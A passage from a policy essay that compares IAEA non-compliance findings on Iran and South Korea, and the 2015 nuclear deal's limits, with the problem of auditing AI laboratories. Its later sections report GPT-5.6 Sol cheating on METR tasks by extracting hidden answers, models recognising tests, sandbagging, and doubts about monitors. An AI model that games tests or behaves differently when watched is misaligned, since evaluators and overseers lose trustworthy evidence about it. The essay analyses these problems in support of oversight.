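| Level reached | 1.2 percent in centrifuges, by Iran's account; low-enriched uranium with lasers | 10.2 percent on average and up to 77 percent with lasers; 0.72 percent with the chemical method |
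| Plutonium | A small amount, separated from 3 kg of irradiated uranium oxide between 1988 and 1992 | About 0.7 g in 2.5 kg of irradiated uranium; less than 40 mg in the separated solution, by South Korea's estimate |
| Uranium metal | 113 experiments that used 376.6 kg of uranium tetrafluoride | About 154 kg, made in the 1980s |
| Plants | Two centrifuge plants under construction at Natanz, one of them on a commercial scale | Laboratory equipment, since dismantled |

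Neither country had made anything close to a bomb's worth of material. South Korea's lasers produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium containing about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the IAEA's 25 kg yardstick. The gas that Iran fed into its test centrifuges contained about 9 grams of uranium-235.

South Korea had enriched uranium to a much higher level than Iran admitted to. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that such a level could only reflect an interest in weapons, and that South Korea had admitted to every kind of violation found in Iran. Both claims go too far. Lasers can enrich a tiny sample very highly in one pass, so a scientist testing the technique might also reach South Korea's peak of 77 percent. And South Korea was not building an enrichment plant. Still, the comparison counts against the view that the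 Board based its decisions only on technical findings.

South Korea's record of cooperation was also mixed. In November 1997, samples from a reactor site in Seoul contained two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium. The IAEA treated the result cautiously because the technique was new. When it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. South Korea acknowledged the work in March 2004, after further samples had confirmed the first result. Heinonen thought the IAEA should have done this kind of repeat sampling at Parchin.

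South Korea was no more forthcoming about the lasers. It refused the IAEA's requests to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. In March 2004 it let inspectors in but did not allow them to take samples, and it kept insisting the laser programme used no nuclear material. After the August disclosure it gave inspectors access to scientists, records and equipment. Even then, some of its work on uranium metal became known only through inspections.

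South Korea said its government had not known of or authorised the experiments. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, KAERI did not tell the science ministry about the enrichment until June 2004, apparently because it thought it could conceal such a small amount. That is a plausible explanation for the laser work, but not for why the state's accounts for 1982 listed a fuel assembly as still in the reactor when scientists had already dissolved it.

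### Iran: two years between the facts and the finding

The IAEA wrote in November 2003 that Iran had followed a "policy of concealment" with "resultant breaches of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement. It also wrote that it had no evidence so far linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme. The second statement was about the work's purpose, which did not have to be established for a finding of non-compliance.

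Governments accepted the facts. The UK Foreign Office (2003) noted that Iran had admitted giving incomplete or incorrect explanations of essentially every activity the IAEA had probed. Yet a month earlier, Britain, France and Germany had reached an understanding with Iran that it would suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol. The three ministers said this should allow the IAEA Board to resolve the immediate situation. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's Safeguards Department when it investigated South Korea and Iran, reports in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that people took this to mean the three countries would not seek to refer Iran to the Security Council that November.

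The Board kept to the understanding. Its resolution (IAEA, 2003) "strongly deplores" Iran's breaches and welcomes its offer of cooperation, but does not find Iran in non-compliance. An earlier draft, the IAEA's *Proposal for a Resolution on the Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2003), had spelled out the bargain, under which the Board would deal with the past failures itself for as long as Iran cooperated.

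The Board made its formal finding on 24 September 2005. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) based it on Iran's breaches of its legal obligations, which had been detailed in a report 22 months earlier, in November 2003. The main change since then was that Iran had resumed work at its uranium conversion plant, ending a suspension that the Board itself described as voluntary and not legally binding.

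The Board found Iran in non-compliance without judging its purpose. In its resolution, the Board said it was "uncertain of Iran's motives" for failing to declare its activities. But when discussing the Security Council's role, it cited the lack of confidence that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful. The case for escalating a documented breach therefore rested partly on suspicion about what Iran wanted. Even then, the Board put off the referral until February 2006. According to the Arms Control Association, the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, said Iran was getting another opportunity to address the IAEA's concerns.

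The vote was 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, including Russia and China. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) attributed the resolution to "pressure by certain powers" and said the split showed there was no international consensus. Iran also argued that by 2006 it had resolved many of the reporting failures, so the delay weakened the case for sending them to the Security Council.

This was a political decision about the findings. It affected when the Board acted, and Iran had a fair complaint about the timing. But the finding itself was as well supported in 2005 as it would have been in 2003.

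### The cost and the benefit of waiting

Goldschmidt (2018) argues in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* that the delay did lasting damage. In November 2003 Iran had no working uranium hexafluoride plant and no working centrifuge plant at Natanz, and it had not begun building its heavy-water reactor at Arak. By early 2006, he writes, nobody could make Iran return to that position.

Hibbs describes what the IAEA gained in the meantime. Inspectors found reprocessing equipment while Iran applied the Additional Protocol, and they used the protocol to visit six locations between June and September 2004. The most startling discoveries came from Iran's own admissions. A prompt finding might have made the IAEA more credible and weakened Iran's later claim to be the victim of a conspiracy, but it might also have ended the cooperation that produced much of this knowledge.

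It is hard to say who is right, because nobody knows what Iran would have done after a referral in 2003. Goldschmidt himself notes that the limited sanctions the Security Council later imposed did not stop the programme, which makes it less likely that earlier ones would have. His argument about precedent is stronger, because once the Board had let a plain breach go without a finding in exchange for cooperation, other states were bound to ask for the same treatment.

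In Belfer Center research, Carlson identifies a further consequence in 2007, when Israel bombed a reactor in Syria instead of reporting it to the IAEA, because it did not want its security to depend on an uncertain process in Vienna and New York. The slow handling of Iran may well have contributed to that view, although Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, long before the Iranian case.

### South Korea: "serious concern" and no finding

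The Board considered South Korea's case on 26 November 2004, when it had not yet made a finding on Iran's breaches. It adopted no resolution, but its chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, issued a conclusion (IAEA, 2004). The Board shared ElBaradei's view that South Korea's failure to report these activities was "of serious concern". It also noted that the quantities were not significant, that there was no sign the experiments had continued, and that South Korea had taken corrective action and was cooperating. It made no finding of non-compliance and did not report the case to the Security Council.

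Ten months later South Korea, then on the Board, voted for the finding against Iran (IAEA, *Board of Governors Vote Tally*, 2005).

Goldschmidt argues that South Korea was plainly in non-compliance, because it had used undeclared material in sensitive activities over a long period. He thinks politics played a dominant part in the Board's decision not to report it. The Board had not yet made a finding about Iran's much worse violations, so reporting South Korea first would have looked odd. South Korea was also taking part in the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. According to a Carnegie Endowment summary, Acton adds that the United States raised few public concerns about violations by South Korea, its ally, but used international meetings to highlight those of other states.

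Libya is his best evidence that the Board had another option. Libya gave up a secret weapons programme in December 2003, and the Board found it in non-compliance the following March. The Board praised Libya for its cooperation and had the case reported to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Council welcomed Libya's decision, and the United States soon began lifting sanctions. The Board could have done the same with South Korea, recording the breach without punishing anyone.

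A few months later, in February 2005, the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare imported uranium compounds, fuel rods enriched to 10 percent, and experiments that had continued until 2003. The Board neither adopted a resolution nor reported Egypt to the Security Council. Goldschmidt thinks the Board probably had the South Korean precedent in mind and also wanted to avoid putting Egypt in the same category as Iran.

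### Whether the difference was justified

The case for treating the two countries differently rests on scale, concealment and cooperation. The scale of their facilities supports it, since Iran was building a commercial-scale enrichment plant and South Korea had a few pieces of laboratory equipment. The amount of uranium in the experiments supports it less, because it was small in both countries and the Board did not excuse Iran on that ground.

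The difference in concealment is one of degree. Iran had misled inspectors for years about nearly every part of its programme. Goldschmidt accepts that South Korea had no systematic policy of concealment and that nothing pointed to military involvement, although he thinks some of its early actions could be read as attempts to hide past failures. South Korea cooperated promptly and fully after August 2004, but before then it had twice kept inspectors out of the building where the enrichment took place.

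These differences are good reasons to respond to Iran more severely, but weaker reasons to reach different conclusions about whether each state had complied. Specialists define non-compliance differently. Goldschmidt would apply the word to any long-running or deliberately concealed failure to declare material or activities. One could argue that 200 milligrams does not meet Carlson's test of a material breach. Even when the facts are clear, governments may still have to decide how serious a breach must be to count as non-compliance.

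Carlson's *Defining Noncompliance* treats a finding of noncompliance as establishing a violation of Article III of the NPT and possibly of Article II, which bans acquiring nuclear weapons. A government that regards a friendly state's breach as harmless will therefore not want to call it noncompliance.

Goldschmidt proposes making the finding of non-compliance closer to automatic. Whenever the Director General sends the Board a special report on one country, the Board would treat it as a report of non-compliance unless the text states otherwise. He thinks the Secretariat would be unlikely to respond by burying awkward cases in its annual report, because the IAEA could not risk being caught covering up a weapons programme.

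He would also have the Security Council agree in advance that a finding triggers wider inspection powers and a halt to the state's nuclear fuel work. But the Council would still choose the level of sanctions, and its permanent members would keep their vetoes. So even this scheme, about as automatic as any seriously proposed, leaves the consequences to governments. It might also increase the pressure on the finding, since a state's friends will work harder to prevent a finding that has larger consequences.

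Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert!*, takes the opposite view. He writes that every non-compliance case has been politically controversial, and that this is inevitable because governments with different interests make the decision. He doubts that any definition would settle the marginal cases and wants the Board and Secretariat to stay flexible. He approves of the Secretariat's practice since 2003 of setting out the evidence and letting the Board decide whether to use the term "non-compliance".

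Findlay is probably right about marginal cases, but Iran's case was not marginal, and flexibility allowed the Board to wait. The Libyan model seems the better compromise for clear breaches. It would have let the Board be lenient with South Korea without giving Iran an argument that it has used ever since.

### Numbers in place of purposes

The nuclear deal of July 2015 went further than the safeguards agreement by prohibiting things that the NPT allowed. Under the deal, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, a level suited to power-reactor fuel, and keep up to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level or the equivalent in other forms. Both limits were to last 15 years. Governments had argued for years about why Iran wanted to enrich uranium, but whether it complied with these limits did not depend on the reason.

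The negotiators chose these limits, together with caps on centrifuges, so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb. At 3.67 percent enrichment, the 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, including about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the IAEA's significant quantity. The powers considered what Iran might do with its uranium when they set the numbers, so inspectors did not have to do so again at every visit.

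The limit on heavy water was less clear. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and reactors that use it can run on natural uranium and produce plutonium well suited to weapons. The deal estimated Iran's needs at 130 tonnes until it had rebuilt the Arak reactor, and required Iran to make any excess available for export. Western governments treated 130 tonnes as a ceiling, but Iran could point to the word "estimated" and argue that it only had to offer the surplus for sale.

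The IAEA measured Iran's stock of heavy water at 130.9 tonnes in February 2016 and 130.1 tonnes that November, against a limit of 130. Both times, Iran soon shipped enough abroad to bring the stock back under the limit. Nobody disputed the measurements, and the American government noted that Iran had not tried to hide the November excess. That excess, a tenth of a tonne or less than 0.1 percent of the limit, was of no military use.

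Critics nevertheless had reason to ask what a limit is worth if a state can exceed it twice in its first year without penalty. In October 2017, Donald Trump cited the two overruns as violations when he refused to certify to Congress that the deal was in America's interest. Both overruns had been measured, and Iran had corrected them within weeks, long before Trump's decision, but they were still useful in a political argument.

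### What counted towards the limits

A numerical limit also requires rules about what to count. The deal left such questions to a Joint Commission made up of Iran, the six powers and the European Union. In September 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security reported that the commission had secretly exempted some enriched uranium in waste from the 300 kg limit. According to the report, the commission had also let Iran keep 19 hot cells, shielded chambers for handling radioactive material, that were larger than the deal normally allowed. Iran had also sent heavy water to Oman, where it did not count towards the 130-tonne limit even though it had no buyer yet.

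The American government denied that the commission had loosened the deal. The exemption for waste was reasonable if Iran could not practically recover the uranium, a technical question that chemists can answer. The deal allowed the commission to approve larger hot cells. The treatment of the heavy water in Oman is harder to defend, because Iran still owned it.

Keeping the exemptions secret did more harm than the exemptions themselves. Outsiders who read the published text would have counted the waste and the heavy water toward the limits, and they had no way of knowing that the parties did not. The parties released the commission's decisions through the IAEA in December 2016. If they had done so at the start, critics would have had to argue about sludge and hot cells on the merits and could not have presented them as leaked concessions.

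### Section T and the named weapons activities

The deal also tried to draw a clear line around weaponization, where the IAEA had spent a decade trying to judge purpose. Section T of its first annex lists activities that could contribute to designing a nuclear bomb, and Iran agreed not to engage in them:

- using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices
- developing or acquiring systems for detonating explosives at many points, if they are suitable for a nuclear device
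- developing or acquiring certain fast cameras and X-ray equipment for studying explosions, if they are suitable for developing a nuclear device
- developing or acquiring neutron sources driven by explosives.

Iran could get the Joint Commission's permission to use the detonation systems and the cameras for non-nuclear purposes, subject to monitoring.

This would have changed the argument over Iran's multipoint initiation system, which Iran said was for conventional munitions. Under Section T, Iran would have to explain that use to the commission before starting work. If inspectors found a system suitable for a nuclear explosive device that the commission had not approved, Iran would be in breach even if its explanation was true. The list was meant to spare inspectors from having to work out what engineers had intended years earlier.

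The rules still required some judgment. An expert must decide whether a detonation system is "suitable" for a nuclear device, and the commission must decide whether to believe a stated non-nuclear purpose. But suitability depends on properties like timing and shape, which an expert can test on the hardware, and the commission would be ruling on a current proposal with the applicant there to answer questions.

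Section T did not specify how anyone would verify compliance with it, whereas other parts of the deal required Iran to declare equipment or admit inspectors. In September 2017 Amano told Reuters that he saw no such commitments in Section T and that this limited the IAEA's tools. He wanted the parties to clarify the section. Russia held that verifying it was outside the IAEA's mandate. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the United Nations, replied that some countries seemed to be trying to shield Iran from inspection, and that without inspections the deal was an empty promise.

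That August, Heinonen and David Albright had argued that the IAEA should ask Iran to declare the listed equipment and should visit military sites where Iran might use it. Supporters of the deal could answer that the Additional Protocol and the deal's procedure for resolving access disputes already let inspectors follow up evidence of forbidden work. That November, the IAEA reported that it was still verifying Iran's other commitments, including those in Section T, but gave no details of what it had checked. The next year, Carlson counted weaponization under the deal among the IAEA's new verification tasks, so he did not share the Russian view.

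Both sides had reasonable arguments. The IAEA could investigate a specific lead about a camera or a test site, but it could not give much assurance that nobody in Iran was running a forbidden simulation. Section T made it easier to say what would count as a breach but did little to help anyone find one. Russia's objection turned even the attempt to look for breaches into a dispute among governments.

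### The overruns of July 2019

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. A year later Iran announced that it would stop observing some of the deal's limits. On 1 July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran's stock of enriched uranium had passed 300 kg, and a week later it verified that Iran was enriching above 3.67 percent. Iran had announced both steps, so inspectors did not have to uncover them or test an explanation for them.

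Iran denied that it was violating the deal, citing provisions under which it could stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part" if the other side restored sanctions. The Trump administration, which had withdrawn the United States from the deal, condemned Iran for exceeding the limits. Britain, France and Germany regretted the American withdrawal but did not accept that it entitled Iran to exceed them. They urged Iran to reverse course and waited until January 2020 to start the deal's formal dispute procedure. Russia and China put most of the blame on the United States.

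The governments all accepted the IAEA's figures, though they had never all accepted the evidence on detonators or the building at Parchin. They disagreed about whether American sanctions excused Iran and how they should respond, and inspectors could not settle either question by measurement.

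## What a safety audit of an AI laboratory has to judge

Inspectors could tell in July 2019 that Iran had passed 300 kg of enriched uranium because the nuclear deal set that limit. An outside assessor of an AI company has no such number to check. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies, develop some of the most capable AI models, which learn from huge amounts of data to write text and computer code and carry out tasks. This work is lawful, so a safety audit has to judge whether a company does it safely enough.

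### What an auditor can measure

Some evaluations test what an AI system can do, some look for bad behaviour, and some assess a company's safety procedures, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An auditor who relies on a company's records must also judge whether the company is acting in good faith.

| Question | What an auditor can measure | What the auditor has to judge |
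|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Its success rate on set tasks | Whether the tasks resemble dangerous work, and whether the testers got its best performance |
| Are the safeguards sufficient? | The share of known attacks they block | How many other attacks would work, and how much harm one could do |
| How will the model behave when nobody is testing it? | Its behaviour in tests and in monitored use | Whether that behaviour will carry over to new situations |
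| Is the company acting in good faith? | Whether its records match its public claims | Why it left something out or chose a particular test |

Capability comes closest to being measurable, because testers can set a task and see whether the model completes it. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results mean much outside the settings tested. Safeguards are harder to measure, because a company can count how many known attacks its filters block but cannot test attacks that nobody has invented yet. The IAEA had the same trouble with undeclared nuclear activities.

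There is no agreed unit for "safe enough." The IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium is a rough estimate of what a bomb requires, and it means the same thing in every country. A comparable figure for AI would need an estimate of how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe, and an agreed level of acceptable risk. There is no record of such catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. The acceptable level of risk is a policy choice, as Amorim's panel said of the remaining uncertainty in Iraq. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is also no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

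Other facts about AI development can be measured. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, including satellite images, energy monitoring and inspections. These methods could help establish how much computing a country has used, but they were not designed to show whether the resulting model is safe.

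### The three scores of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate the model's "50 percent time horizon", a measure of the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. The estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

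The calculation starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their times to estimate how long each task takes a human expert. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because at t = h the chance is exactly one half. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model should complete two-thirds of one-hour tasks and one-third of four-hour tasks.

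The horizon is therefore not the length of time a model can work alone. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and success criteria a computer can check. The human completion times come from people new to the project, who take longer than an experienced employee would.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

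| How METR scored a cheating attempt | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A made-up example shows why the results can differ so much. Suppose the model attempts a 20-hour task six times, solving it honestly twice, cheating three times and failing once. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is two out of six, or 33 percent. If the cheating attempts are discarded, the rate is two out of three, or 67 percent. If they count as successes, it is five out of six, or 83 percent. If the model had cheated all six times, discarding those attempts would leave no data. This happened with several of METR's most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval for the discarding rule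 extends to 11,400 hours.

Each rule can misstate the model's skill. A model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the work, so counting the copy as a success overstates its skill. Counting it as a failure may understate that skill, because the model might have been able to do the work honestly. Discarding the attempt inflates the score if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. To choose correctly, METR would need to know what the model would have done if it had not cheated. For some purposes, METR should also treat the cheating as a capability, since a model that can find a hidden answer in a test system may be able to break into other systems.

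METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, and only 5 of the 228 take a person that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The two higher estimates are well above that limit. The 11.3-hour estimate is below it, but depends on METR having caught the cheating and on how it treated the attempts it caught. METR also thought the wording of its instructions could affect how often a model cheats.

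The choice greatly affected how advanced the model looked. A horizon of 11.3 hours roughly matched that of Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out.

METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones on software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a reasonable use of the evidence, but a trend is a poor guide to whether a new model has broken from it, and the scores came from the company under review.

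METR's problem was mainly deciding what to count as success. More runs of the same tasks would not have solved it, whereas better instruments do reduce measurement error at a plutonium plant. Longer tasks that are harder to cheat on would help, so this weakness in the measure may be temporary.

### Checking a risk rated "low"

Companies usually publish a "system card" with a new model, reporting their tests and their view of its risks. In July 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions as "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. Misaligned actions go against what the developer intends. The worry is that a model with access to sensitive systems could take such actions and conceal them.

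On 1 September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, put the risk at "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to its own greater uncertainty, after it had disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. That was a good reason to adjust the rating, but an auditor could not confirm the new rating by measuring the models alone, because it also reflects how confident Anthropic was.

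An auditor can still test the argument for the rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being caught. An auditor could give a model a hidden task, have another system watch it, and count how often the model succeeds unnoticed.

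An auditor could also test Anthropic's monitoring figures. Anthropic reported in the Opus 5 card that the model had tried to get round restrictions or gain illegitimate access to a service in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. That is reassuring only if the monitors catch most such attempts. The auditor could plant known examples in the records and count how many the monitors flag. If they flagged half, the true rate might be about twice the reported one, provided the planted cases resembled the real ones.

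Another of the eight claims is that Anthropic's "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that it has considered the ways harm could happen. An auditor can check this only by looking for a danger that Anthropic missed. Finding one would be strong evidence against the claim, but finding none might only mean that the auditor missed the same danger.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, suggests that an outside party could review a developer's sensitive internal evidence and publish only its conclusion. That would protect trade secrets, but readers would have to trust the reviewer, much as readers of IAEA reports had to trust the agency's judgment of contested intelligence on Iran.

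### A threshold with a number

Anthropic also has a numerical threshold. Its safety policy requires it to determine whether AI has dramatically accelerated AI research, which it interprets as AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. A model would also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Anthropic used to rely on "rule-out" tests, which were hard enough that a model failing them was unlikely to be dangerous in this way. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two, so Anthropic stopped treating the tests as evidence that a model was below the limit. Its main reason for saying that Opus 5 could not replace researchers was that its staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to doing so. The staff were well placed to judge this, but an outsider cannot repeat their experience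 the way it could repeat a test.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining the pace of research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace had exactly doubled, the acceleration due to AI would be a little under the threshold.

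METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

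METR also reviewed Anthropic's August assessment of the risks from automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An audit can usefully bring out this kind of disagreement, which a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would hide.

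Anthropic's next release made the threshold harder to interpret. Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.88 (95 percent interval 1.62 to 2.28) and concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi objected that 32 of the 100 recalculations behind the estimate gave 2 or more, so Anthropic could not rule out a doubling. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledged the day after the release that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

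The best estimate was below 2, but 2 was well within the interval. Whether this result requires action depends on whether a company must act when it has probably crossed a threshold or when it cannot rule that out. The IAEA's Board faced a similar choice over Iran's unverified uranium in June 2026. Anthropic could settle its own case by stating in advance how much confidence it requires.

### Models that recognise a test

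The hardest question in the audit is how a model will behave when nobody is testing it. Auditors mostly have to infer this from tests, but newer models often recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) defines "evaluation awareness" as the ability to tell testing from real use and adapt to it, for instance by behaving more safely during tests. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

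The concern is how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. A model that recognised tests but behaved the same way in them as in ordinary use would still give auditors good evidence.

Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that evaluation awareness rose from 1 or 2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in experimental models. Some models searched for files with names such as "grader.py" and reasoned about how they would be graded. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they added it. These experiments are more informative than the percentages because they indicate that a model can look safer in a test than it would otherwise be.

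*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) discusses a newer measurement. Anthropic gave investigators tools for examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during simulated conversations. An AI judge then scored each conversation from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of conversations scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

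These percentages are not comparable with Hobbhahn's because the methods and models were different. The 43 percent figure also does not mean that the model would have behaved badly in that share of real conversations. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. An auditor would need to compare the same model with and without the awareness on otherwise identical tasks.

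Realistic tests are another possible remedy. Anthropic used real company code when auditing Opus 5 and thought it unlikely that evaluation awareness had significantly undermined its conclusions. Auditors can also examine ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit lab Transluce, answered that this would not let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, because samples of ordinary use show how a model has behaved so far, but an auditor may need to know what it would do with a dangerous opportunity that has not yet arisen.

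Evaluation awareness also makes good results harder to interpret. METR considered GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour and would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR might be more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they could have learned to avoid detection. The CIA reasoned similarly about Iraq when it treated evidence for rockets as evidence of a cover story. METR's position is more defensible because METR identifies deep access to the company's internal systems as a way to tell a safer model from one that hides its dangers better.

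Mallen told NPR that researchers now have fairly strong evidence against the more alarming explanation, that current systems game their tasks to serve a very long-term goal.

### The Fukushima water review

The IAEA has also had to judge safety when nobody was accusing a government of a hidden purpose. Japan asked it to review a plan to release treated water from the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant into the sea. The treatment removed most radioactive substances but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, so the plant's operator would dilute the water to less than 1,500 becquerels of tritium per litre. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. The World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water is 10,000 becquerels of tritium per litre.

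In its July 2023 report, the IAEA concluded that the plan was consistent with international safety standards and would have a negligible radiological effect on people and the environment. It supported its judgment of "negligible" by comparing the expected radiation doses with established limits, and it could take its own samples and have other laboratories analyse them.

China rejected the conclusion. Its government said the report did not fully reflect the views of the participating experts and could not serve as permission for the discharge. It also questioned the operator's data, the long-term reliability of the treatment system and Japan's choice of the sea over other ways of disposing of the water. When the release began in August 2023, China banned imports of Japanese seafood.

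Some of these objections deserved an answer. The release would take decades, so a review in 2023 could not prove that the equipment would keep working, and the IAEA promised to keep monitoring. China was also right that the report did not show that releasing the water into the sea was the best option. Japan had asked for the review after deciding on the release, so the IAEA did not assess Japan's justification for that decision. Grossi wrote that the report was neither a recommendation nor an endorsement. But these objections were not evidence that the water would hurt anyone. According to Japanese government figures, some of China's nuclear plants release more tritium each year than Japan planned to.

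A safety review can therefore become a political dispute even when intent is not in question. The agreed units still helped, because a critic who doubted the tritium level could ask for a sample and measure it. China joined the sampling in 2024 under an agreement with Japan and began to lift the ban in 2025. When an AI company rates a risk as "low", its critics have no comparable unit with which to check the rating.

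### A hidden purpose and an uncertain property

The nuclear comparison fails at an important point, because an AI developer may not know how its own model would behave in a new situation. If Iraq had wanted the aluminium tubes for centrifuges, somebody in Iraq would have known, and a sufficiently open government could have produced any orders, drawings or witnesses. Anthropic, by contrast, could give an auditor every document it has and still be unable to say how a model would act when given opportunities it has never had.

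So a false reassurance from an AI company is much weaker evidence of deceit than a false declaration by a state. An auditor who is satisfied that a company is honest still has not established that its model is safe. A model may also behave differently under test even if its developer had no wish to deceive, because training can produce behaviour that nobody at the company intended.

AI auditors also have an advantage over nuclear inspectors. Inspectors could not repeat Iran's 2003 experiments to find out what they were for, but an auditor with access can run the same model thousands of times, change one detail of its situation and examine its internal activity. The main difficulty is choosing test situations that resemble those in which the model's behavior will matter.

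An AI audit is much more like a weapons inspection when it has to judge the company's good faith. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. thezvi calls it "plausible" that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model to stay below its threshold, but offers no direct evidence, and ordinary changes late in training could also explain the difference. An auditor could measure the gap by running both versions, but would need training records, internal messages and interviews with the people who made the changes to find out why it existed. The IAEA similarly needed committee minutes and engineers to explain the tolerances of Iraq's tubes.

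## Disputes over the independence of AI evaluators, 2025 and 2026

METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol only because OpenAI gave it access. In its published account, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of that account. An evaluator in this position needs the goodwill of the company it is judging. Most disputes about AI evaluators in 2025 and 2026 grew out of this commercial dependence, and few involved government interference.

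### The pledges of September 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack was one reason an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, giving dire warnings about where the technology was heading. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

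On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. CNBC (2026) reported that the pledges left open who would pay the evaluators, what they would see and whom they would report to.

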